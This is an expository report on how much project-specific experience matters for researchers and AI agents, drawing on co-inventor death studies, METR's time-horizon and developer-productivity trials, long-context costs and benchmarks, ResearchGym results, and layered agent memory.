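A researcher who has spent five years on a project usually gets more done than one who joined last month, but experience may not be the reason. Managers try hardest to keep their best people, and people leave projects that are going badly. A simple comparison of long-serving researchers and newcomers mixes the value of experience with these other differences. Economists therefore look for events that take people away more or less by chance, such as early deaths, and measure what happens to the colleagues who remain.

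The kind of experience an event removes also matters. The table lists four kinds, with examples from the project about the order of training text.

| Kind of experience | Example | When a researcher loses the benefit of it |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | How to design a clean experiment | Seldom, except through illness or long disuse |
| Knowledge of a field | Which published results other labs have failed to repeat | On moving to another field |
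| Knowledge of a project | Which eleven orderings gave poor results | On moving to another project |
| Knowledge of particular colleagues | Whose code needs a second check | When the colleague leaves |

AI companies can train general skill and much of a field's knowledge into a model in advance, so studies that isolate knowledge of a project or colleagues are the most useful here.

### When a co-inventor dies

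Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked patents to tax records for more than 750,000 American inventors from 1996 to 2012. They identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and matched each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 people who had shared a patent with one of the dead inventors with 13,350 who had shared one with a living match. The estimated effect of a death is

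(change among co-inventors of the dead) − (change among co-inventors of the living matches)

which removes anything that would have happened to both groups anyway, such as slower growth in earnings with age.

The two groups had similar trends before the deaths and diverged afterward. After eight years, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, or about $7,000 a year. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. The gap opened gradually, probably because patents take years to produce and those filed soon after a death come largely from earlier work. These losses are substantial given how little most of the pairs had collaborated, as recorded in patents. The typical survivor had shared only one patent with the person who died, filed six years before the death.

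Disruption at the inventor's workplace does not seem to explain the losses. Inventors who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor but had never shared a patent with them lost nothing and patented slightly more. The effect was about as large when one member of the pair worked at a university and the other at a company. Survivors' patenting fell by about 9% on average after the death, but by only about 3% when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the dead inventor. Most of the lost patents were therefore for inventions that the pair would have made together.

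A partnership might be valuable because the two people suited each other from the start, or because they learned to work together. Survivors in places with many similar inventors found new co-inventors sooner, but they lost just as much as survivors elsewhere. If initial fit were what mattered, they should have recovered faster, because another good match is easier to find in such places. The loss also grew steadily with the time since the pair's first joint patent application, and four more years increased it by about as much as the average loss. Both results suggest that the value builds up over time. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall loss, because the length of partnerships and where survivors lived were not random.

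Of the four kinds of experience, knowledge of particular colleagues is the one this study comes closest to isolating. The survivors kept their own skills, knowledge of the field and memory of past projects. But they lost whatever the dead inventor knew as well as the working relationship. A pair that has worked together for ten years may also have built up joint knowledge of many related projects along with an understanding of each other's habits, and the data cannot separate the two.

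Surviving inventors' earnings showed no clear fall when the inventor who died had earned less than they did. This is some evidence against the idea that detailed project knowledge is hard to replace, because junior people often do most of the daily work and may know the equipment and the failed attempts better than anyone else on the team. However, the estimates are imprecise, and earnings are only a rough guide to who did what.

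Bankruptcy can also break up teams. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that after a company went bankrupt, inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer patents, and those patents had less impact. Inventors who moved to a new firm together became more productive. This fits the view that much of people's useful knowledge belongs to the group and moves with it, although the teams that chose to stay together may have been the best ones.

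### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, all aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They compared 5,267 of these stars' coauthors, who were on the faculties of American medical schools, with coauthors of living stars who had similar careers and publication records. After a star died, the coauthors' output of papers, weighted by how often the journals are cited, fell by about 8%, or about 5% excluding papers written with the star. The decline became statistically significant after three or four years, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering.

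Unfinished joint projects explain little of this, because on average nine years had passed since the pair's last joint paper. Coauthors who had published with the star in the previous three years did not lose significantly more than others, and neither did those with ten or more joint papers. But the quarter of coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost roughly a tenth more of their output than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that these coauthors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

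The result is mainly about knowledge of a field, particularly access to someone else's knowledge. It provides little evidence about project context, since few of the pairs had a project under way. Inventors, by contrast, lost more when the collaboration had been long or recent. Jaravel and colleagues suggest that the benefit of working with a star may not depend much on how closely people work together.

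The effect also holds for coauthors who are not stars. Jaravel and colleagues cite Fabian Waldinger's research on the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists, which removed coauthors for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Waldinger found no loss among other colleagues at the same university, which matches the finding for inventors.

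### The same surgeon in different hospitals

An agent opening an unfamiliar repository still has its general skill but lacks local knowledge. Surgeons who operate at several hospitals are a closer parallel than the survivors in the studies of deaths, who lose a colleague but stay in a familiar setting.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons and measured quality by patient deaths. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently performed there, but not with the number performed at other hospitals. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reason was the surgeon's familiarity with the hospital's assets, according to the summary in Healthcare Economist (2009).

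Comparing each surgeon's results across hospitals holds general skill and knowledge of the field roughly constant, leaving local knowledge, which the studies of deaths cannot isolate as well. Some of this local knowledge probably resembles knowledge of a project, such as how the hospital organizes its operating rooms, and some is knowledge of particular nurses and anaesthetists. But nobody assigned the surgeons to hospitals at random. If doctors referred more patients to a surgeon at the hospital where that surgeon already had good results, practice and performance would rise together even if the surgeon learned nothing there.

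The finding is still a reason not to assume that a highly skilled newcomer needs no local experience. Surgeons who operate at several hospitals have already had years of training, and further practice elsewhere apparently did little to improve their results at a given hospital.

### Forgetting on an aircraft production line

Organizations can also lose experience when production slows and workers leave. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's labor records for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. At first, production followed a learning curve, in which each doubling of total output cuts the labor per unit by a similar percentage. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth as much as the first, but the hours per plane rose after that.

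A standard learning curve cannot explain the increase, because it counts every plane ever built as experience, however long ago workers built it. Benkard instead let experience fade:

E(t) = δE(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E(t) is the company's stock of experience in month t, q(t − 1) is the number of planes it completed in the previous month, and δ is the share of experience that survives each month. The equation has the same form as the earlier model of handovers between sessions, with months in place of sessions. An unusually productive company might also sell more planes, which would confuse cause and effect. Benkard therefore used changes in oil prices, world income and other outside conditions to isolate differences in production that Lockheed's own productivity did not cause.

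The best estimate of δ was about 0.96, which means that about 61% of the company's experience would survive a year (0.96^12). At a steady rate of production, the stock of experience would level off at 25 months' worth. Experience was also specific to the product. Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter body in 1978, and only about 70% of the production tasks carried over between it and the earlier versions, even though the same plants built both.

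Individual workers may have forgotten very little. Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year, and after layoffs it often could not rehire the same workers. Its union contract also let senior workers move into other jobs, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into positions they had to learn. The data cannot separate the loss caused by forgetting from the loss caused by people leaving or changing jobs. The study comes closest to isolating knowledge of a project, but it measures what the whole organization retained.

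Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a reply by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analyzed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They examined that company's MD-80 as well as the L-1011. Costs rose slightly around strikes but soon returned to normal. When they also accounted for strikes, parts shortages and airlines' demands for parts from unfinished planes, they found a much smaller role for organizational forgetting.

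The evidence from strikes is not decisive, because supervisors kept the lines going and the strikers came back, whereas workers whom Lockheed laid off often did not. But if missing parts caused much of the increase in labor, the 61% figure is too low. Parts shortages at Lockheed were measured only indirectly, for lack of direct data, so the right figure for the L-1011 remains uncertain.

### Newcomers and long-lived teams

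Experience can also get in the way of new ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow fields of 452 leading life scientists who had died with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in these fields, as the earlier study would suggest, but people who had never worked with them published more. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) quotes an earlier version of the 2019 paper, which put this increase at 8% on average.

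Many of the additional papers came from people who had been working in other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders had probably stayed away before because they were reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. The stars did not seem to have kept them out by controlling funding or journals. Fewer newcomers entered where the star's remaining collaborators formed a close-knit group or had influence over funding and publication.

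The death of a very experienced researcher can therefore hurt close colleagues while helping the field move in a new direction. The newcomers brought general skill and knowledge from elsewhere and could read everything that researcher had published, so the result doesn't show that they succeeded because they lacked experience. They also started their own projects, which is easier than taking over someone else's unfinished one. This makes the study better evidence about who should choose the next research question than about who could finish the current experiment.

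Teams may also become less inventive if they stay together too long. Ralph Katz's 1982 study of 50 research and development groups found that groups whose members had worked together longer communicated less with outsiders who had useful information, and that their technical performance suffered. Jaravel and colleagues, however, found that the value of a partnership kept growing at about the same rate over the years they could observe. The two studies measured different things, so both findings could be true. A long partnership may be hard for its members to replace even if its ideas are getting stale. If the same applies to agents, a laboratory might want one agent that remembers the whole project and another that comes to the problem fresh.

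### What the human losses imply for agents

The percentages in these studies are poor estimates of what an agent loses when it starts a new session. The surviving inventors still remembered their joint work, whereas an agent without notes loses its own memory of the project, possibly every day. In that respect, the human figures could be far too low.

In other respects, these estimates could be too high. An inventor's death removes labor and new ideas as well as knowledge, and a replacement may need years to become as useful. A laboratory can save an agent's weights, transcripts and notes, then start ten identical copies from the same point, so software has no exact equivalent of the layoffs in which Lockheed lost its experienced workers. Knowledge of colleagues may also be easier for agents to acquire, because copies of one model have much the same strengths and blind spots, and a lesson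 about working with one should apply to the others. Agents would still have to get to know the people on the project.

None of these comparisons varied how well people had documented what they knew. Thorough records from the dead inventors might have greatly reduced their co-inventors' 15% loss, or barely changed it. The studies are strong evidence that accumulated knowledge is valuable and that people are slow to rebuild it, but they don't show whether one mind has to hold that knowledge continuously or whether a series of short-lived agents could keep it in shared records.

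## Software trials: what knowing the codebase is worth

In software, researchers can time someone who knows a project and a skilled person who doesn't on the same task, then give that task to an AI agent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this on a small scale. The results affect how to interpret its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

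### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest took about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Then they ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

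p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people time t. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than h.

The people who set the times for the longer tasks were professionals in software, machine learning or security. They had about five years of relevant experience but were new to the task. Kwa and colleagues designed the tasks to need little project context. Their example of such context is a programmer who maintains a software package and can guess the cause of a bug by remembering earlier ones. Leaving this context out makes the comparison fair, because the person and the agent start with the same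 information, but it also means the tasks need much less context than a typical job in the middle of a larger project.

### Maintainers and contractors on the same jobs

To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared the time maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve several issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from one of METR's own repositories. The comparison included four pairs of times. Maintainers also scored the contractors' work, and a score of 0.75 or more meant they could accept it without changes.

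| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1.0 |
| Change the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Fix one half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1.0 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

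Kwa and colleagues summarize the contractors as taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The low end comes from the one contractor whose work the maintainers could not accept, so an acceptable version would have taken longer. In the other three pairs, the contractor took 14 to 19 times as long.

These ratios could be misleading for longer jobs. The contractors needed between 64 and 93 extra minutes each time, whether the maintainer had taken 5 minutes or 20. That looks more like a one-time delay for newcomers than a multiplier. If the delay is about 80 minutes, a job that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor a little over nine. If newcomers are always ten times slower, the same job would take two working weeks. Four pairs are too few to show which is closer to the truth, especially as three of them were five-minute jobs. On a large project the answer is probably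 somewhere in between, because newcomers will have new questions about each unfamiliar part of the code.

Some of the extra time was due to missing knowledge of the field rather than of the project, because some contractors had to look up the tools and statistical methods that the repository used. The AI models, by contrast, could use the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase.

Kwa and colleagues gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would. All of the roughly 30 attempts to add the comments to the ten files failed, though a maintainer did it in five minutes. Current models are far stronger, but time horizons are still measured in the hours a skilled newcomer would need, whereas an agent on a research project would replace people who already know the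 project.

### The 2025 trial with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how much AI tools help people who already know a project well, whereas the maintainer comparison tested agents against people. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

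The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. This result is now historical, since it comes from the tools of early 2025.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these were the developers' familiarity with their projects and their undocumented knowledge of the code. AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well and on those that required little reference material. One developer said the AI often behaved like a new contributor and made its edits in the wrong place, much like the second compiler team that Naur described. Another knew what data the code would have to handle, so he knew a certain line had to stay for older material to keep working, but he found this very hard to convey to the model.

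The trial randomized AI use but not how well the developers knew the code. It is therefore good evidence that the tools slowed these developers down, but much weaker evidence about why. Even a tool that knew the project perfectly would save an expert less time on a familiar job, because the expert already needs less time to do it. The evidence about undocumented knowledge also comes only from what developers said, and Becker and colleagues describe their whole analysis of causes as speculative.

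Unreliability was another of the five reasons. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most of them often had to make major changes to the code they did accept. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, but they left out documentation or important tests, or broke the style rules. Projects commonly include such requirements in their contributor guidelines, so unwritten knowledge can't explain all of the failures.

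### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (including 10 from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include no effect.

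The true savings are probably larger, because the study often missed the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to decline. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI.

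To see how large this error can be, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer submits only the first six, the measured saving will be 10%. METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound. It also warns that the recorded times are unreliable for developers who run several agents at once.

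The tools had apparently gone from slowing the returning developers down to speeding them up, even though the developers still knew far more about their projects than the AI did. Missing context did not stop AI from becoming useful to experts. But the developers chose the tasks and could correct the results, so they were supplying the context themselves. The trial can't show how the agents would have done without them.

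The difference between the two groups is also weak evidence against the view that context was the main obstacle. METR drew the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where there should be less unwritten knowledge for an AI to miss. Their estimated gain was smaller than the returning developers', though that view suggests it might be larger. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

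### Time horizons in November 2026

By early 2026 the strongest models were becoming too capable for METR's original tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the tasks that determined the time horizon had taken contractors eight hours or less. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

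The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be the time people need to get started. In recordings watched by Kwa and colleagues, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which takes a model very little time.

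METR's update of November 2026 added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

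It is not yet settled whether newcomers to a project are slower throughout a task or only at the start. If contractors are always 5 to 18 times slower than maintainers, 27 hours of their work corresponds to between 1.5 and 5.5 hours of a maintainer's. If they only need an extra 80 minutes to get started, it corresponds to nearly 26 hours.

Models did less well where success is hard to check or slow to become clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which is based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations,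 while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

### Missing context or weaker judgment

An agent that lacks project context should do well once it has an insider's information, but an agent with poor judgment would still choose badly. The most useful comparisons therefore start people and agents with the same information, so that any remaining gap can't be due to project context.

METR's coding tasks meet this condition, and on them the gap has largely closed. If the same agents do worse than insiders on similar work in a real project, missing context is a plausible explanation. The test with philosophical arguments nearly meets the condition too, since most of what a reader needs is on the page. Weaker judgment is the more likely explanation there, although agents might also not know the standards the human scorers share.

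Poor judgment can also look like missing context. In one task that Kwa and colleagues used, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to send requests to a program. The agents typically guessed the request format and read the file only after getting an error. Someone who saw only the wrong guesses might conclude that the agents needed better notes, when they had good ones they hadn't yet read. These models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do this less.

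Results from real work inside AI companies are harder to interpret because the tasks are messier and depend more on local knowledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours at most on such tasks, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. A tenfold gap is about what we would expect from the maintainer comparison if OpenAI measured the tasks by its own staff's time, but a lack of clear feedback could also produce a gap that large. METR has studied research at Anthropic too, though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

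The weak results on designing evaluations could have either cause. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have and which ideas have failed, and a model may not. But the newer models did better than the older ones, despite presumably having no more experience of METR's projects, so much of the earlier shortfall was probably due to weaker general ability, including judgment. METR could investigate the rest by giving skilled outsiders the same brief as the models. If its staff found the outsiders' designs just as useless, missing context would be the better explanation.

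## Long context windows and learning within a session

A model that can read an entire project may not need to remember it between sessions. A harness could load six months of code, logs and messages into the context window at the start of each session, giving the agent access to everything in the record as it works. Whether this is practical depends on how much long contexts cost to run, how quickly research fills them, and how well models use the information in them.

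### How attention uses earlier tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. In each of the model's layers, an operation called attention lets the newest token draw on earlier ones. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values vᵢ:

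output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query. Tokens whose keys match the query closely get the most weight. Since the weights add up to one, thousands of loosely related tokens can together take weight away from the one that matters, which may be partly why accuracy falls as the window fills.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the system stores them instead of computing them again. Each token takes up

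2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, the result is about 0.33 megabytes, which is where Patel's figure for Llama 3 70B comes from. A million tokens need about 330 gigabytes. That is more than four 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold, even before they load the model itself.

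Storage saves the model from processing old text again, but the model still has to read the stored numbers for every token it writes. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy one engineer's use of Claude Code consumed over ten weeks. In a typical request, the model wrote 389 tokens with about 153,000 stored tokens in its context. Reading the stored tokens took an estimated 3.7 watt-hours, and processing them as new text would have added another 9.3. Starting every task in a fresh session would have cut the estimated total by about 60%. These figures are rough because nobody has checked the energy model against measurements at such context lengths.

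Re-reading also accounts for most of the bill. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex. Re-reading stored context made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, although providers charged only about a tenth as much for it as for new text. Anthropic has since cut its re-reading price by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If every re-reading price in the study had fallen by that much, the developers' total bill would have been about 45% lower.

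Model designers have several ways to reduce the memory:

- **Sharing keys and values.** Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so the 0.33 megabytes is already an eighth of what it would otherwise be.
- **Looking back a shorter distance.** The primer *Gemma 4* describes how Google's open-weight model mixes layers that attend only to nearby tokens with layers that attend to all of them. If 60 of the 80 layers in the example looked back only 1,000 tokens, a million-token context would need about 82 gigabytes. Information from further back would then have to pass through the other 20 layers.
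- **Storing less precise numbers.** Using one byte for each number instead of two halves the memory, with some risk to accuracy.

Providers can also move stored context to slower, cheaper hardware while an agent waits for a tool. *Coda* (2026) reports that the stored context of coding agents already spans several levels of memory and storage.

### How fast research fills a window

At an assumed 50,000 tokens an hour, a million-token window would last 20 hours. Zhu and colleagues' data suggest it would last about four and a half. The agents took about 357,000 steps in 2,783 hours of work, or 128 an hour, where a step is one call to the model and any tools it then used. Each step typically added 1,700 to 1,800 tokens to the context, so it grew by roughly 220,000 tokens an hour. The 2,783 hours exclude time the agents spent waiting for people. If up to an hour of each wait is counted, the window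 would last about 12 hours.

Research may fill a window more slowly than ordinary programming, because a training run can take hours and add only a few lines to the log. But six months of eight-hour days at the measured rate would produce about 220 million tokens, enough to fill 220 windows. Even at 50,000 tokens an hour, the record would fill 50 windows. An agent's full record of six months' work therefore would not fit in the window, although Patel suggested that a new employee's first six months might.

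A shorter version might fit. Much of the record is old file contents and tool output, and the current code, a table of results and the main discussions might come to less than a million tokens. But a person or program would have to choose what to include, and could leave out the one line about the test questions. Most everyday coding never reaches this point. Only 9.7% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied went through compaction, but those averaged 3.7 compactions each.

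Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for a well-funded laboratory. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens of new input. Re-reading now costs about 25 cents per million tokens, assuming it used to cost a tenth of the new-input price. At 128 steps an hour, an agent with a full window would spend about $32 an hour on re-reading, probably less than an AI researcher's hourly pay.

### Finding one fact and combining many

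The simplest tests of long contexts hide a fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. A harder version, MRCR, puts eight nearly identical requests into a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. The table gives scores close to the million-token limit. The first three models' scores are for a million tokens and come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. OpenAI tested the other two on lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens.

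| Model | MRCR score with eight requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025 and the others in 2026. Window sizes have changed much less than scores over this period and are still about a million tokens for the leading models.

Finding a fact is easier than following a chain of facts that depend on one another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows the difference in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. With 28,000 tokens of context, the model found the hidden strings in all 30 trials and identified the most common words in 27. But it correctly tracked a variable through six successive changes in only 10 of 30 trials, compared with all 30 at 2,000 tokens.

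Much larger models show a similar pattern on GraphWalks, which fills the context with a list of links between the nodes of a network. One type of question asks for a node's parents, the nodes that link directly to it. Another asks for a breadth-first search, in which the model follows links outward from a starting node, one step at a time. Agentpedia reports these scores from Anthropic's tests, on a scale where 100 means no missing or wrong nodes:

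| Question | Context length | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1 million | 83.3 | 97.5 |
| Breadth-first search | 256,000 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Breadth-first search | 1 million | 68.1 | 79.4 |

Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on every row, but both scored more than ten points lower on the search with a million tokens of context than with 256,000. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

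A model can get questions that combine many facts wrong because it misses some of the facts, even if it reasons well. *MemLens* (2026) includes questions that need evidence from three to eight earlier conversations. When given only the relevant conversations, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90% correctly. The models had trouble collecting all the evidence from a long history, because missing one conversation was enough to make a count wrong. If misses are independent, an agent that finds each relevant fact 96% of the time would find all ten facts it needs only about two thirds of the time.

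Agents may therefore do better by gathering the relevant parts of a record before they reason about them. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model to manage its own context. The model matched GPT-5.4 at combining information across documents longer than 40,000 tokens, though GPT-5.4 received each document whole.

### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested agents on something much closer to a research project. From 1,387 papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025, the researchers selected five with objective scores and experiments small enough for a single GPU. They removed each paper's new method from its repository but kept the data, the scoring code and the baselines, which were the older methods the paper had improved on. The agent had to devise its own method and beat the baselines.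 The five tasks contained 39 sub-tasks, most of which tested the method on different datasets or settings.

An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It could search the web, but not for the original papers. It beat the best baseline in one of the 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

In its one success, the agent found a new way to identify which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. The method scored higher than the published solution on one measure (0.589 versus 0.463) and lower on the other (0.525 versus 0.602). Averaging the two ratios puts it 7% ahead. While developing the method, the agent kept track of its results, made changes in small steps, and recovered from errors without repeating work.

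Context length was one of seven recurring causes of failure. As runs went on, agents called tools incorrectly and made things up. Tool output filled the window with irrelevant text, and summaries lost important details. Scores typically stopped improving after about nine hours, which Garikaparthi and colleagues consider consistent with agents losing track as the context grew. Resuming the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10 did not help.

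Several results point to other problems. The agents usually settled on one approach early and tried small variations of it, which could also explain why progress stopped. When the researchers told the agent the main idea of the missing method, it still couldn't beat the baselines. Another agent, running in Claude Code, repeatedly checked a log file that hadn't changed for about eight hours. It noticed the old timestamp but guessed that the output was delayed, when the training run had actually crashed. Better memory would not have been enough, because the evidence was already in the agent's context window.

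The main tests used GPT-5. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex attempted each task once, with twice the time and budget. All three models date from 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, among others. The 1-in-15 success rate is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. The long-context scores above and METR's results on optimization tasks suggest that current models would do considerably better.

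### Whether learning in context is enough

Some of the best evidence that models can learn within a session comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules players have to discover by playing. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that it reached this score with a harness that kept its earlier reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. In the default harness it scored 62.7%. The model's weights were the same in both cases, which suggests that much of its success depended on keeping what it had already worked out. A later section covers comparisons in which plain in-context learning beat purpose-built memory systems.

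A common objection is that models can pick up a few new rules this way but handle many interrelated new ideas poorly. Suppose one ordering of the training text scored a point higher in April than another had in February. To judge whether it is better, the agent has to consider that the test questions changed in March, that repeated runs differ by half a point, and that the two runs may have used different batch sizes. The breadth-first search scores support the objection, since they fall as the record grows even when every link is exact and clearly stated.

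However, the strongest version of the objection is hard to reconcile with recent mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. Such proofs require many new intermediate results that depend on one another. But mathematicians state their results precisely, and a proof is either valid or not. A research project also includes half-formed explanations and results that nobody fully trusts, and neither network puzzles nor proofs show how well a model can keep track of hundreds of those.

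In-context learning may well be enough for a research task that fits in one window. A six-month project would overflow the window dozens of times, so the agent's performance would depend on which parts of the record it kept in context and whether it could find the rest.

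## Notes, retrieval and offline review of memory

A long project's full record won't fit in the context window, so most agents rely on notes to carry what they learn from one session to the next. Whoever writes a note has to guess what will matter later. The agent then has to find the note when it is needed, and somebody has to correct it if it is wrong or out of date.

### How a lesson reaches a later session

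Suppose the agent in the running example is editing the training script when the researcher mentions why the batch size is 256. Her remark is in the session's transcript, but a new session doesn't load that transcript, so it needs another way to get the remark. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), an account of its experiments with Claude, distinguishes four layers of memory. The table applies them to the remark, following the Korean summary by Park (2026), *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*.

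| Layer | What it holds in the example | How a later session gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Her exact words, among thousands of lines of tool output | By searching |
| Notes | A short file giving the reason for the batch size | By opening the file |
| Wiki | A page on training settings, with links to notes on hardware and noise | By following links |
| Text loaded at the start | One line in the project's index that points to the page | Automatically |

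The model usually decides what to copy from the transcript into the notes, unless the user asks it to remember something or edits the project file directly. Sawers (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory* that Claude Code has written its own notes since February 2026. BestHub's *What to Store and When to Skip*, an unofficial reading of the program's source code, lists what the harness instructs the model to leave out, including code patterns, change history, bug fixes and details of work in progress. An agent can find most of these in the repository. But the model might also leave out a failed ordering as a passing detail of that day's work, and then the transcript would be the only record of the attempt.

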